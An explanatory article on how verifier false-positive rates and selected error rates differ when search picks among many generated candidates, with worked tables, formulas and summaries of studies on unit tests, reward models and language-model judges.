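# Measuring verifier false-positive rates on outputs selected by search

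## What a verifier is and which error rate is being measured

In machine learning, a *verifier* is a program or model that judges whether a candidate answer to a problem is right. Examples include unit tests, which run code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones; rules that match a final answer against an answer key; models trained to score solutions (*reward models*); and language models prompted to act as judges. The candidates come from a *generator*, usually a large language model, which can produce a different solution each time it attempts the same problem. *Search* means producing many candidates and using the verifier to help choose one to return. In its simplest form, *best-of-N*, the generator draws N candidates and the system returns one that the verifier accepts, or the one with the highest score.

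Generating more candidates raises the chance that at least one is right, but the user receives only one, and most verifiers make mistakes in choosing it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish oracle verifiers, such as a proof checker that never passes an invalid formal proof, from imperfect ones, such as unit tests and language-model judges. Researchers often measure an imperfect verifier on *typical samples*, which come straight from the generator without selection. People who use search see *selected outputs*, where the share of errors can be several times higher.

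### A problem with several sampled solutions

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) includes several solutions that OpenAI's GPT-3 models wrote for grade-school maths problems. One problem is to find the total weight of Cindy's school books. The maths and science books weigh 2 pounds each, the French book 4, the English book 3, and the history book twice as much as the English book. The answer is 17 pounds.

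One sampled solution leaves out the maths and science books and arrives at 13. Another counts only one of the two-pound books and arrives at 15. A third doubles the combined weight of the French and English books to get the history book, and arrives at 25. A verifier with 6 billion parameters and a verifier with 175 billion parameters each selected the best of a pool of candidates, and one picked the solution that ends at 13 while the other picked the one that ends at 15. Both solutions add correctly but leave out books they should have counted. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a verifier much smaller than its generator still worked well, and took this as a sign that verifiers may often rely on fairly coarse cues. Correct arithmetic could be one such cue.

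### Accepting and ranking

Some verifiers accept or reject each candidate on its own, as unit tests do. Others score each candidate, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Stroebl and colleagues use "verification" only for accepting and rejecting and call the other procedure "ranking", though they note that people often call rankers verifiers too.

Suppose a verifier scores the solution ending in 15 at 0.71, the one ending in 17 at 0.64, and the other two much lower. A system that returns the highest-scoring solution returns 15. A system that picks at random among the solutions scoring above 0.5 returns 17 half the time. Raising that threshold to 0.7 makes the second system worse, because only the wrong solution, 15, scores above it.

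The two procedures also differ when no candidate is right. A verifier that accepts or rejects may reject every candidate, and the system can then abstain or keep sampling. A ranker always has a top candidate, so the system always returns something. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) analyses both procedures. With a random choice among accepted candidates, accuracy cannot exceed the average quality of what the verifier accepts. With a ranker and a large pool, accuracy depends on the quality of the candidates with the very highest scores, which may be better or worse than that average.

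### The rates, from one table

Suppose the generator writes 100 solutions to the book problem, and 20 of them end with the answer 17. A verifier then accepts or rejects each solution.

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Wrong candidates | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

Suppose a verifier checks 20 correct candidates and 80 wrong ones, and accepts 18 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones. The *false-positive rate* is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts (8 of 80, or 10%). The *true-negative rate* is the share of wrong candidates that it rejects (72 of 80, or 90%). The *true-positive rate* is the share of correct candidates that it accepts (18 of 20, or 90%). *Precision* is the share of accepted candidates that are correct (18 of 26, or 69%). The *selected error rate* is the share of selected outputs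 that are wrong. If search returns a random accepted candidate, this rate is 8 of 26, or 31%.

In this example, the verifier accepts one in ten of the wrong candidates, but almost one in three of the answers it accepts are wrong. Both rates count the same 8 wrong candidates, but the first divides by all wrong candidates and the second by all accepted ones. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) use the same definitions in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and point out that if a system keeps sampling until the verifier accepts something, its accuracy converges to the verifier's precision, the share of accepted candidates that are correct.

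The false-positive rate can't distinguish good verifiers from bad ones when it is computed on outputs selected by search. Search returns only answers the verifier accepted, so the verifier's false-positive rate on the wrong ones is always 100%, however good it is. The share of selected outputs that are wrong does vary, but the verifier's own verdicts can't be used to measure it, because the verifier accepted every one of those outputs. Measuring it requires another source of truth, either a *stricter check* that was not used in the search or an *audit*, in which people or a stronger grader mark a sample of the accepted answers.

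Pooling accepted candidates across problems can also understate how often search returns a wrong answer. Suppose the same verifier, which accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones, checks 100 candidates on each of two problems. The easy problem has 80 correct candidates and the hard one has 10. On the easy problem it accepts 72 correct candidates and 2 wrong ones, and on the hard problem it accepts 9 of each. Of the 92 candidates accepted in total, 11 are wrong, or 12%. But search returns one answer per problem, and the chance that it is wrong is about 3% on the easy problem and 50% on the hard one, an average of 26%. The pooled figure is lower because the easy problem supplies most of the accepted candidates.

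The choice of denominator makes the same kind of difference in a working system. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a search for olympiad proofs in which two versions of a model each judge a proof eight times, and the verifier accepts the proof only if all 16 judgments are favourable. The developers chose this strict rule because an accepted proof ends the search for that problem, and no later stage can correct a mistake. They then checked the verifier on 300 proofs, 25 that it had accepted and 275 that it had not. Two of the accepted proofs were wrong. The developers report a "false-accept rate" of about 1%, which is those two proofs as a share of all the incorrect proofs in the set. The same two proofs are 8% of the accepted proofs. The 1% figure, unlike the 8% figure, also depends on which rejected proofs were in the set, and the developers drew these from across the range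 of verifier scores.

### Several quantities under one name

Published work uses "false positive rate" for more than one of these shares, sometimes within a single paper. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the chance that the verifier passes an incorrect solution, which is 10% in the book example. A few paragraphs later, its table of "False-Positive Rates" gives the share of verifier-approved answers that human experts judged wrong, which corresponds to the 31%.

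*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), on DeepMind's system for programming contests, defines the false positive rate differently. The researchers took 50 problems that a model had "solved", meaning that at least one of its programs passed the tests, and read one passing program for each. Their false positive rate is the share of those programs that were wrong, which was 30% on HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, and 62% on the first version of their own contest problems. This is close to a selected error rate, and it depends on the amount of search. The researchers note that fewer samples tend to lower it. The model had 200 tries at each HumanEval task and a million at each contest problem, so the two percentages do not compare the two sets of tests on equal terms.

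Stroebl and colleagues plot a false positive rate that rises with the number of attempts. The false positive rate in the strict sense is one minus what they call soundness. It is 25% for one model on HumanEval, and their theoretical model holds it constant however many attempts the generator makes. The plotted rate can rise because it is measured on solutions accepted after a given number of attempts, and the problems that need many attempts are mostly hard ones.

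Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, change both the numerator and the denominator of the false-positive rate. They count right answers with flawed reasoning and divide by the number of answers that an automatic answer-matching rule marked correct.

### What counts as wrong

A solution can be wrong because its final answer is wrong or because it reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning. For example, someone who forgot the maths and science books and added the French book twice would get 4 + 4 + 3 + 6 = 17, which would match the answer key.

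Cobbe and colleagues trained their verifiers on labels based only on the final answer, and acknowledged that some solutions with flawed reasoning would count as correct. In one of their printed examples, the verifier gives a low score to a solution with the right final answer but a faulty explanation. That score is a false negative if solutions are graded by final answer, but it is appropriate if they are graded by reasoning.

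Which meaning to use depends on what the answer is for. If only the number matters, checking it against the answer key is enough. A proof has no final answer to look up, so only its reasoning can be graded. Grading reasoning takes more judgement. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to look for skipped steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misread concepts, but allowed them to overlook slips that did not affect the result, so stricter instructions would have produced a higher count.

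To see how much the choice matters, suppose that 5 of the 20 solutions in the table that end in 17 got there by invalid steps, and that the verifier, with all its verdicts unchanged, had accepted 4 of those 5.

| | Wrong means a wrong final answer | Wrong includes invalid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 8 of 80 = 10% | 12 of 85 = 14% |
| True-positive rate | 18 of 20 = 90% | 14 of 15 = 93% |
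| Precision | 18 of 26 = 69% | 14 of 26 = 54% |
| Selected error rate | 8 of 26 = 31% | 12 of 26 = 46% |

Counting flawed solutions with right answers as errors raises the false-positive rate only from 10% to 14%, because the 80 plainly wrong candidates make up most of its denominator. It raises the selected error rate from 31% to 46%, because such solutions are rare among all candidates but common among accepted ones. The choice of definition therefore matters most on selected outputs. Wang and colleagues instead measure the share of accepted right answers that rest on bad reasoning, which here is 4 of 18, or 22%. The same 100 verdicts thus give 10%, 14%, 22%, 31% or 46%, and one could defend calling any of these the false-positive rate.

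### Verifiers that score steps

An *outcome reward model* gives one score to a whole solution, while a *process reward model* scores each step. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained a process reward model on about 800,000 human judgments of single steps. They scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct, so ten steps at 0.95 give about 0.60. They used the model to rank finished solutions, and its lead over an outcome model widened as the number of solutions per problem increased towards 1,860. That comparison graded solutions by their final answers.

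Process reward models can also steer a search while the solution is being written, a use that *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists beside re-ranking. The generator proposes several next steps, the model scores them, and the generator continues from the best ones. In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compared the two uses on six sets of maths problems. In 61.4% of cases, at least one of eight independent solutions had the right answer. Their larger model picked a right one 51.0% of the time when ranking finished solutions, and reached 55.0% when steering. Their model judges a step after the generator has completed the solution from that point. The six other process reward models they tested both ways all did worse at steering than at ranking, some slightly and some clearly. Steering can go wrong when, as in an example from *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026), a search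 guided by step scores alone keeps choosing steps that are correct but make no progress toward an answer.

### Where the worry came from

The suspicion that search finds a verifier's mistakes goes back at least to Cobbe and colleagues, whose result is now dated because it concerns a 6-billion-parameter verifier from 2021. As they increased the number of candidates the verifier ranked for each problem, accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates and then began to fall. They suggested that beyond that point the risk of finding solutions that fool the verifier outweighs the benefit of more search. The fall in accuracy does not prove this by itself, but another of their results fits it. Letting several top-ranked solutions vote on the answer, which protects against a single solution with an undeserved high score, worked better than returning the first. The best number of voters grew with the pool,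 from 3–5 among 100 candidates to about 30 among 3,200.

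## Theory: why errors concentrate among selected outputs

Longer searches can return wrong answers more often, even if the verifier's error rates stay constant. Extra draws add little on easy problems, where the verifier has usually accepted an answer already, so most newly accepted answers come from hard problems. If the system returns the highest-scoring candidate, a larger pool also produces more extreme scores, and wrong answers may be common among those. Elementary probability is enough to calculate the size of both effects.

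### Uneven difficulty

Consider a single problem. Let p be the chance that one candidate is correct, t the verifier's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. One draw gives a candidate that is both correct and accepted with probability a = tp. It gives an accepted candidate, right or wrong, with probability s = tp + f(1 − p). Search draws N candidates and returns a random one of those that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the system abstains, which counts as a failure. Iyengar proves that the chance of returning a correct answer is

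S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Returning a random accepted candidate gives the same odds as returning the first accepted one, because the order of the draws carries no information. The probability that the first acceptance comes at draw k and is correct is (1 − s)^(k−1) × a. Summing this from k = 1 to N gives the formula.

The factor 1 − (1 − s)^N is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one candidate, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the verifier's precision on this problem. It does not depend on N, so the chance of success cannot exceed a/s however many candidates the system draws, and an accepted answer to this problem is wrong with probability 1 − a/s. Iyengar points out that once the verifier has accepted one candidate, further draws on the same problem cannot raise the chance of success, so the system can use them on other problems.

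With this kind of search, the selected error rate rises only when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the verifier has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and the generator solves half the problems 80% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. On an easy problem, the probability that an answer is both correct and accepted (a) is 0.72, and the probability that it is accepted (s) is 0.73, so 98.6% of accepted answers are correct. On a hard problem, a is 0.009 and s is 0.0585, so only 15.4% of accepted answers are correct.

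| Draws per problem | Problems with a right answer returned | Problems with a wrong answer returned | Selected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 3% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 51% | 10% | 16% |
| 10 | 53% | 20% | 27% |
| 100 | 57% | 43% | 43% |

With one draw per problem, 93% of accepted answers come from easy problems. With 100 draws, the verifier accepts an answer on nearly every problem, so half of the accepted answers come from hard problems. The error rate among selected answers rises from 7.5% to 43%, even though the verifier's false-positive rate stays at 5%.

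This effect is hard to detect in small trials. In this example, the gap in success between the verifier and an ideal one, which has the same true-positive rate but never accepts a wrong answer, is under 1 percentage point at 4 draws and 23 points at 100 draws. Iyengar shows that, in general, the gap is at most N times the average false-positive rate, where N is the number of draws. A verifier with a low false-positive rate therefore performs almost as well as the ideal one until N is large.

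In the table, search still raises the share of problems answered correctly from 36% to 57%, but Stroebl and colleagues also subtract a penalty for each wrong answer returned. If that penalty equals the benefit of a right answer, net benefit in the example peaks at three draws. At 100 draws it is less than half that of a single draw, even if computation is free.

Real problem sets are this uneven. Stroebl and colleagues found that the difficulty of coding tasks was strongly bimodal, with models solving many tasks in a few attempts and repeatedly failing the rest. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average. Ten tries include a correct answer on 61% of problems, rather than the 96% expected if every problem were equally hard, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

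*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) shows the same effect in an experiment with controlled verifier errors. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, 20.9% of single samples were right, and choosing among 32 samples with a perfect verifier raised accuracy to 77.2%. Flipping a random 10% of the verdicts lowered accuracy to 53.1%, and flipping 30% lowered it to 28.7%. With half of them flipped, it was 21.1%, no better than not selecting. If every problem had the same 20.9% solve rate, the success formula would give about 70% and 38% for the 10% and 30% cases. Uneven difficulty is probably why the measured values are lower, since equal solve rates would also have put accuracy with the perfect verifier close to 100%.

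### Answers accepted late

The number of tries it took to get a single accepted answer is also evidence of how reliable that answer is. Rao and colleagues analyze this for training data, where a larger sampling budget adds problems on which the verifier at first accepted nothing. They assume that the verifier accepts every correct candidate (t = 1) and has the same false-positive rate f on every problem.

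Under these assumptions the verifier accepts a share s = p + f(1 − p) of candidates, and the share of accepted candidates that are wrong is f(1 − p)/s. This share falls as p rises, so accepted answers are least reliable where the generator is weakest. Nobody knows p for a given problem, but the tries give an estimate. If the first acceptance comes at the Nth try, the observed acceptance rate is 1/N. Setting s = 1/N and solving for p gives

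p = (1/N − f)/(1 − f), or zero if this is negative.

Substituting this into f(1 − p)/s and simplifying, the estimated chance that the accepted answer is wrong is

f(N − 1)/(1 − f), up to a maximum of 100%.

If the verifier's false-positive rate is 5%, about 5% of accepted outputs are wrong when the observed acceptance rate is 1 in 2, 37% when it is 1 in 8, and 79% when it is 1 in 16. At 1 in 20 or lower, all of them are wrong, because a generator that never solves the problem would get a wrong answer past the verifier once in 20 tries on average.

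An estimate of 100% is too confident, because a generator with a modest chance of success would also sometimes get one acceptance in 20 tries. Rao and colleagues therefore give a Bayesian version with a uniform prior on p, and they prove that the expected share of wrong answers still rises with N. Their integral for this share simplifies to Nf/(1 + Nf), which is 50% at N = 20. The table compares both estimates with the directly calculated share for the half-easy, half-hard problem set from the previous example.

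| First acceptance at try | Estimate from 1/N | All values of p equally likely | Half-easy, half-hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 9% | 20% |
| 8 | 37% | 29% | 84% |
| 16 | 79% | 44% | 85% |
| 20 | 100% | 50% | 85% |

The error rate rises in all three columns, but the values differ widely because a late acceptance is only evidence that the problem is hard. In the half-and-half set, a problem that takes eight tries is almost certainly one of the hard ones, so the error rate then stays at the 85% for hard problems. If all problems were equally hard, the number of tries would provide no information.

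The assumption that the verifier accepts every correct candidate matters little. If it accepted only half of them, the estimate from 1/N would change from 37% to 33% at 8 tries and from 79% to 78% at 16. The assumed false-positive rate, f, matters much more. At 16 tries, the estimate is 79% if f is 5% but 15% if f is 1%. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that f varies between problems. For example, a lucky guess passes more easily on a multiple-choice question than on an open one. Their human graders did find more wrong answers among those that took more attempts.

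### The top of the score range

The calculations so far concern verifiers that accept or reject. Rankers have a different weak point. Iyengar gives the chance that the top-scoring candidate is correct as

P_N = N × p × E[H(Y)^(N−1)]

Here Y is the score of a random correct candidate, H(y) is the probability that a random candidate, correct or not, scores below y, and E is the average over Y. Any of the N draws can win. Each draw is correct with probability p, and it wins if the other N − 1 candidates all score lower. This form assumes that ties have zero probability.

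When scores fall into a few bands, a second version is easier to read. Let R_b be the share of candidates in band b or below, and c_b the share of candidates in band b that are correct. If the system breaks ties at random, P_N is the sum over all bands of

(R_b^N − R_(b−1)^N) × c_b

The expression in brackets is the chance that the best of N candidates falls in band b. As N grows, this chance approaches 1 for the highest band that candidates can reach, so P_N converges to the precision in that band. With continuous scores, P_N converges to the value that precision approaches at the top of the score range. If precision approaches no single value there, this limit does not apply.

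Suppose that 0.5% of all samples are wrong answers that outscore every correct one. The system returns a wrong answer whenever its pool contains at least one of these samples, which happens 5% of the time with 10 draws, 39% with 100, and 92% with 500.

To see how this combines with the ordinary benefit of search, suppose the generator is right 40% of the time on this problem. The top band holds the 0.5% of candidates just described. The middle band holds 40%, of which 90% are correct. The bottom band holds the remaining 59.5%, few of which are correct. The table compares the success rates of a system that returns the top-scoring candidate and one that returns a random candidate from the top or middle band.

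| Draws | Top-scoring candidate is correct | Random candidate above the threshold is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% |
| 4 | 78% | 78% |
| 10 | 85% | 88% |
| 100 | 55% | 89% |
| 500 | 7% | 89% |

Both systems use the same scores. With the threshold, good candidates in the middle band far outnumber the 0.5%, but with ranking, a single candidate from that 0.5% is enough to make the system fail the problem.

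A measured score is the sum of true quality and measurement error, so choosing the highest score favours candidates with large positive errors. Smith and Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. It makes the score of a selected output a poor guide to whether that output is right. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) applies the idea to systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the ones that test well. Suppose a change does harm of size e, and the test has normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation e. The system keeps the change only if the noise is larger than e, and in those cases the test overstates the change's value by about 1.53e on average.

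Ruling out a rare bad top band takes many samples. On the example problem, it takes about 600 graded candidates to have a 95% chance of seeing even one from the 0.5%. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) study how many samples are needed to certify a whole curve of accuracy against number of draws. They prove that any valid method must generate on the order of K/ε answers, where K is the largest number of draws and ε is the tolerated error, because an unseen answer might outscore everything so far and change the result. For 64 draws and a tolerance of about 3 percentage points, K/ε is 2,048. Yet the median curve in their 185 sets of scored answers came within about 3 points of its best value by the tenth draw, so evaluators may be tempted to stop measuring there.

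### The ROC curve near zero false positives

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes all of this with the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. Each threshold on the score gives the verifier a false-positive rate F and a true-positive rate T. The curve plots T(F), the highest true-positive rate available at a false-positive rate of at most F. Strict thresholds lie near F = 0, at the bottom left, and lenient ones near F = 1, at the top right. Everything below is about the curve for one fixed problem and one generator.

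For best-of-N, Dorner and colleagues prove that the accuracy is

1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, with ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))

where the integral runs from 0 to 1 and N is at least 2. The part after the minus sign is the chance that a wrong candidate wins. One of the N draws is wrong with probability 1 − p. Its rank among wrong candidates, counted from the top, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and this rank is F. It wins if the other N − 1 candidates all score below it, and each does so with probability ψ(F).

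ψ is largest at F = 0 and raising it to a high power makes every smaller value negligible, so for large N only the start of the curve matters. The theorem on the limit is as follows. Assume that the scores are either discrete or have a density, and that T is continuously differentiable near F = 0. If T(0) > 0, the accuracy of best-of-N tends to 1 as N grows without bound. If T(0) = 0, it tends to

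T′(0)p / (T′(0)p + 1 − p)

where T′(0) is the slope of the curve at the origin.

If T(0) > 0, some correct candidates score higher than every wrong one, so a large enough pool will contain one of them and the search will select it. Otherwise, the slope at the origin measures how much more common the highest scores are among correct candidates than among wrong ones. A slope of 1 gives a limit of p, the accuracy of a single sample. A slope of 9 gives a limit of 90% if half the samples are correct, 69% if a fifth are, and 8% if one in a hundred is. In the example with the bad top band, the slope at the origin and the limit are both 0.

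With two candidates, accuracy depends instead on the area under the entire curve, which is the chance that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one. The verifier from the last table, which places the 0.5% of bad candidates in the top band, has an area of 0.909. A second verifier that differs only in placing them in the middle band has an area of 0.913. Best-of-2 is right 59.6% of the time with the first and 59.8% with the second, a difference that almost no experiment would detect. As the number of candidates grows, accuracy approaches 0% with the first verifier and 89% with the second.

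Dorner and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any verifier whose best-of-N accuracy has a limit below 1, any number of draws n, and any positive margin, there are two other verifiers whose accuracies stay within that margin of the original's for every N up to n. As N grows without bound, the accuracy of one approaches 1 and that of the other approaches 0. They prove similar results for systems that draw until a candidate clears a threshold, which they call rejection sampling. These results show what is mathematically possible, but they do not show that real verifiers often collapse.

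Their experiments do show real verifiers diverging at higher numbers of draws. They drew 1,000 answers to each of a small set of questions and had language models score them. On one GSM8K question, the verifiers gave nearly the same best-of-N accuracy up to three draws and then diverged. Across the full GSM8K test set, a small and a large model from the Qwen3 family did equally well as verifiers at low numbers of draws but differed noticeably at higher ones. The formula also closely matched the measured accuracies, but the researchers used the same 1,000 answers to estimate the curve and to simulate the search, so the match is more a check of the mathematics than a test of forecasting.

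An ROC curve is concave if its slope never increases from left to right, which means that a higher score never indicates a lower chance of being correct. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the curve is concave, best-of-N accuracy never falls as N grows. Cobbe and colleagues, however, saw average accuracy fall beyond 400 candidates. If candidates are independent draws, this implies that the curve is not concave on some problems, where some high-scoring group contains a larger share of wrong answers than a group below it.

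Rejection sampling approaches the same limit as best-of-N as its threshold gets stricter. When the curve is concave, it is also at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of draws. The precision ceiling also applies to training. Dorner and colleagues consider reinforcement learning in which the reward is the verifier's accept-or-reject verdict and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the best policy approaches the distribution that rejection sampling produces, with the same share of wrong answers.

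Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, reach the ceiling for accept-or-reject search by another route. They treat search as moving probability from the generator's distribution towards the correct answers. If nothing limits how far the search may move it, the shortfall from perfect accuracy is

(1 − p) × (1 − pJ/s)

where J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For the schoolbook problem in the previous section, p is 0.2, J is 0.8 and s is 0.26, which gives 31%, the selected error rate in that table. They also find a range in which allowing the search to depart further from the generator's own distribution has no effect at all, because the verifier's errors alone determine the shortfall.

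### When selection lowers the error rate

Ranking does not have to go wrong at large N. If the top band has a lower error rate than the rest, selection reduces errors, and more search reduces them further. If 99% of the top-band candidates in the three-band example were correct instead of none, best-of-10 would be wrong about 10% of the time and best-of-500 less than 2% of the time. A concave ROC curve is steepest at the origin, so the ranker's precision in the limit of large N is at least as high as the precision at any fixed threshold.

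Both outcomes occur in practice, sometimes with the same scoring method. Iyengar tested a score that combines many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, the top-scoring candidate was right 86–93% of the time for pools of 4 to 64 candidates, compared with about 81% when language-model judges chose. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the top-scoring candidate was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when using a single judge's verdict.

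*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives a general condition for the favourable case. Suppose a score is the sum of true value and an independent error, and very large errors are extremely rare, as under a normal distribution. If the true value has no upper limit and a finite mean, the expected true value of candidates scoring above a threshold grows without bound as the threshold rises. The theorem depends on that independence, and because it concerns quality on an unlimited scale, it does not transfer directly to answers that are simply right or wrong.

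Improving a verifier may also do little for best-of-N accuracy if some wrong answers still get the highest scores. *T1* (2025), on verifiers that use tools such as code to check answers, proves that best-of-N accuracy rises for every N of 2 or more if the verifier rejects more wrong answers. The proof assumes a generator that gives one right answer or one wrong answer with equal probability, so all wrong answers are alike. In that model, with a true-positive rate of 90%, raising the true-negative rate from 90% to 95% raises the limit from 90% to 95%. When wrong answers differ, the limit may not rise. In the three-band example, a tool that caught every wrong answer in the middle band would cut the false-positive rate at the threshold from 7.5% to under 1%, but the ranker's limit would stay at zero because the 0.5% in the top band would still rank first.

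### Independent draws and fixed verifier rates

Iyengar's formulas, like those of Dorner and colleagues, assume that the candidates for a given problem are independent draws from one distribution. Systems that produce near-copies on purpose, or that revise earlier attempts, break this assumption, and the formulas' predictions can then be too high or too low. A pool of 10 independent answers with 10 copies each has a 5% chance of containing one of the bad 0.5%, compared with 39% for 100 independent answers. If the search uses the verifier's scores to decide which attempts to revise, the share of high-scoring wrong answers may not stay at 0.5%, because each round starts from the candidates that scored highest. Iyengar notes that the formulas do not model duplicated answers and that this may bias predictions, particularly at large N.

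The worked example on difficulty also assumed that the verifier has the same false-positive rate on every problem, and this assumption has a large effect. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts half of the wrong answers on one hard problem in ten and none on the other nine, which keeps the average rate on hard problems at 5%. The selected error rate at a single draw is still 7.5%. At 10 draws it is 9.5%, compared with 27% for the uniform verifier, and with unlimited draws it falls to 5.6%, compared with 43%. On nine hard problems in ten, only a correct answer can pass, so the search eventually finds one, though this takes more than 100 draws on average.

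Iyengar found that the public tests for programming-contest problems accepted no wrong programs on most problems and many on a few. When false positives are concentrated like this, a single average rate can greatly overstate how often a long search ends in error, and it does not show which problems the errors come from. On SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, a language model that judged proposed fixes was more lenient on easy bugs. Giving each bug its own error rates, instead of one shared pair, cut the error of Iyengar's forecasts from 5.4 to 2.7 percentage points. The false-positive rate also changes with the generator, and a judge's repeated verdicts on the same answer are not independent.

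On SWE-Bench Verified, the verifier gave higher average scores to the bugs that agents solved more often. A random correct fix outscored a random wrong one 79% of the time when fixes were pooled across bugs, but only 75% of the time within a single bug. Search compares candidates for the same bug, so the pooled figure is too optimistic. Predictions for top-score selection also depended heavily on the assumed distribution of the highest scores. The forecast was 5 points too high with the observed tail and 7 points too low with a normal distribution in its place.

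## Experiments that hold back a stricter check

Researchers can measure the selected error rate by using the verifier to select answers during search, then scoring those answers with a stricter check, such as a much longer set of unit tests. Repeating this with different numbers of candidates gives the rate at each amount of search.

The search must never use the stricter check. Otherwise, it would favour wrong answers that the stricter check mistakenly accepts, and those errors would go uncounted. To measure the selected error rate, researchers need to run the stricter check only on the answers that search returned. The false-positive rate also requires running it on candidates that the verifier rejected, because the denominator is all wrong candidates.

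### Short test suites for search, long ones for scoring

Much later work builds on an experiment by Stroebl and colleagues. They used two sets of coding tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, which come with a few unit tests per task. These original tests served as the verifier. The stricter check was HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions from the EvalPlus project with many more tests per task. The researchers collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP, using models from small open ones such as Vicuna 7B to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

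They first estimated the verifier's precision, which caps the accuracy that unlimited search can reach. For each model, they measured what fraction of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the extended ones. Precision was lower for weaker models and rose almost linearly with single-sample accuracy on both task sets. For many weaker models, it was below GPT-4o's accuracy in one attempt, so no amount of resampling could close the gap. Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct.

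In a second experiment on HumanEval, the researchers varied the limit on attempts from 1 to 200. For each task, they went through a model's programs in random order and stopped at the first one that passed the original tests. That program earned one point if it also passed the extended tests and lost a penalty if it did not. A task scored zero if no program passed the original tests within the limit. They averaged the results over 1,000 random orders and tried penalties from 0 to 8 points.

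As the number of attempts grew, the share of returned programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was at most five for each of the four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though the calculation assumed that computing cost nothing.

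Their measurements for Llama 3.1 8B help explain why the best number of attempts is so low. They called a task easy if the model solved it in at least half of its attempts. The 58% of tasks that were easy had an average success rate of 87%, and the other 42% averaged 13%. The original tests accepted every correct program and 25% of wrong ones. If every task had its group's average success rate, 16% of returned programs would be wrong with one attempt, 21% with a limit of two and 28% with a limit of twenty. With a four-point penalty, one attempt would earn an average of 0.12 points per task, and a limit of two would lose 0.04.

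Stroebl and colleagues also read ten of the programs that passed only the original tests. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests did not catch this because they contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs. Some of these failures are debatable, since the task descriptions do not always specify what a program should do with unusual input.

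### The same programs, counted another way

Iyengar replicated the link between a model's accuracy and its false-positive rate on three benchmarks. For HumanEval and MBPP, Iyengar reanalyzed programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released, which adds no independent samples. The new evidence comes from CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems, on which Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from three open models, using the public tests as the verifier and the full set of tests as the stricter check.

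On HumanEval, Iyengar's false-positive rate, the share of wrong programs that were accepted, was 1.5% for Vicuna 7B and 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, this rate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with single-sample accuracy, where 1 means that the two orderings match exactly. The correlation was 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP, and the three CodeContests models followed the same order. Stroebl and colleagues had written that weaker models produce false positives at higher rates, but they measured the share of accepted programs that were wrong.

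Iyengar then tested whether verifiers that give scores also accept more wrong answers from strong generators. Nineteen reward models scored answers by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B to the MATH-500 problems. With one fixed threshold for both generators, 16 of the 19 reward models accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller model's. Iyengar then set a separate threshold for each generator, chosen so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these thresholds, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often.

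Most of these reward models therefore gave higher scores to the larger model's answers, right and wrong alike. Setting a higher threshold for that model offsets the shift, but unit tests have no threshold to raise. The correction also requires answers from each generator that are known to be correct, and the evidence covers only two generators from one family on one set of maths problems. A uniform shift does not change which answer ranks first when all the answers come from one generator, but in a pool that mixes two generators, it could rank the larger model's wrong answers above the smaller model's right ones.

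### Fifteen generators and fifteen verifiers

Stronger models also make mistakes that language-model verifiers find harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and 14 open models as both generators and verifiers. Each model gave 64 answers to each of 2,347 maths problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 questions on reasoning in ordinary language. Each verifier then read a sample of eight answers per problem from each generator, half of them correct where possible, and wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The verifiers did not see the answer key, which served as the stricter check.

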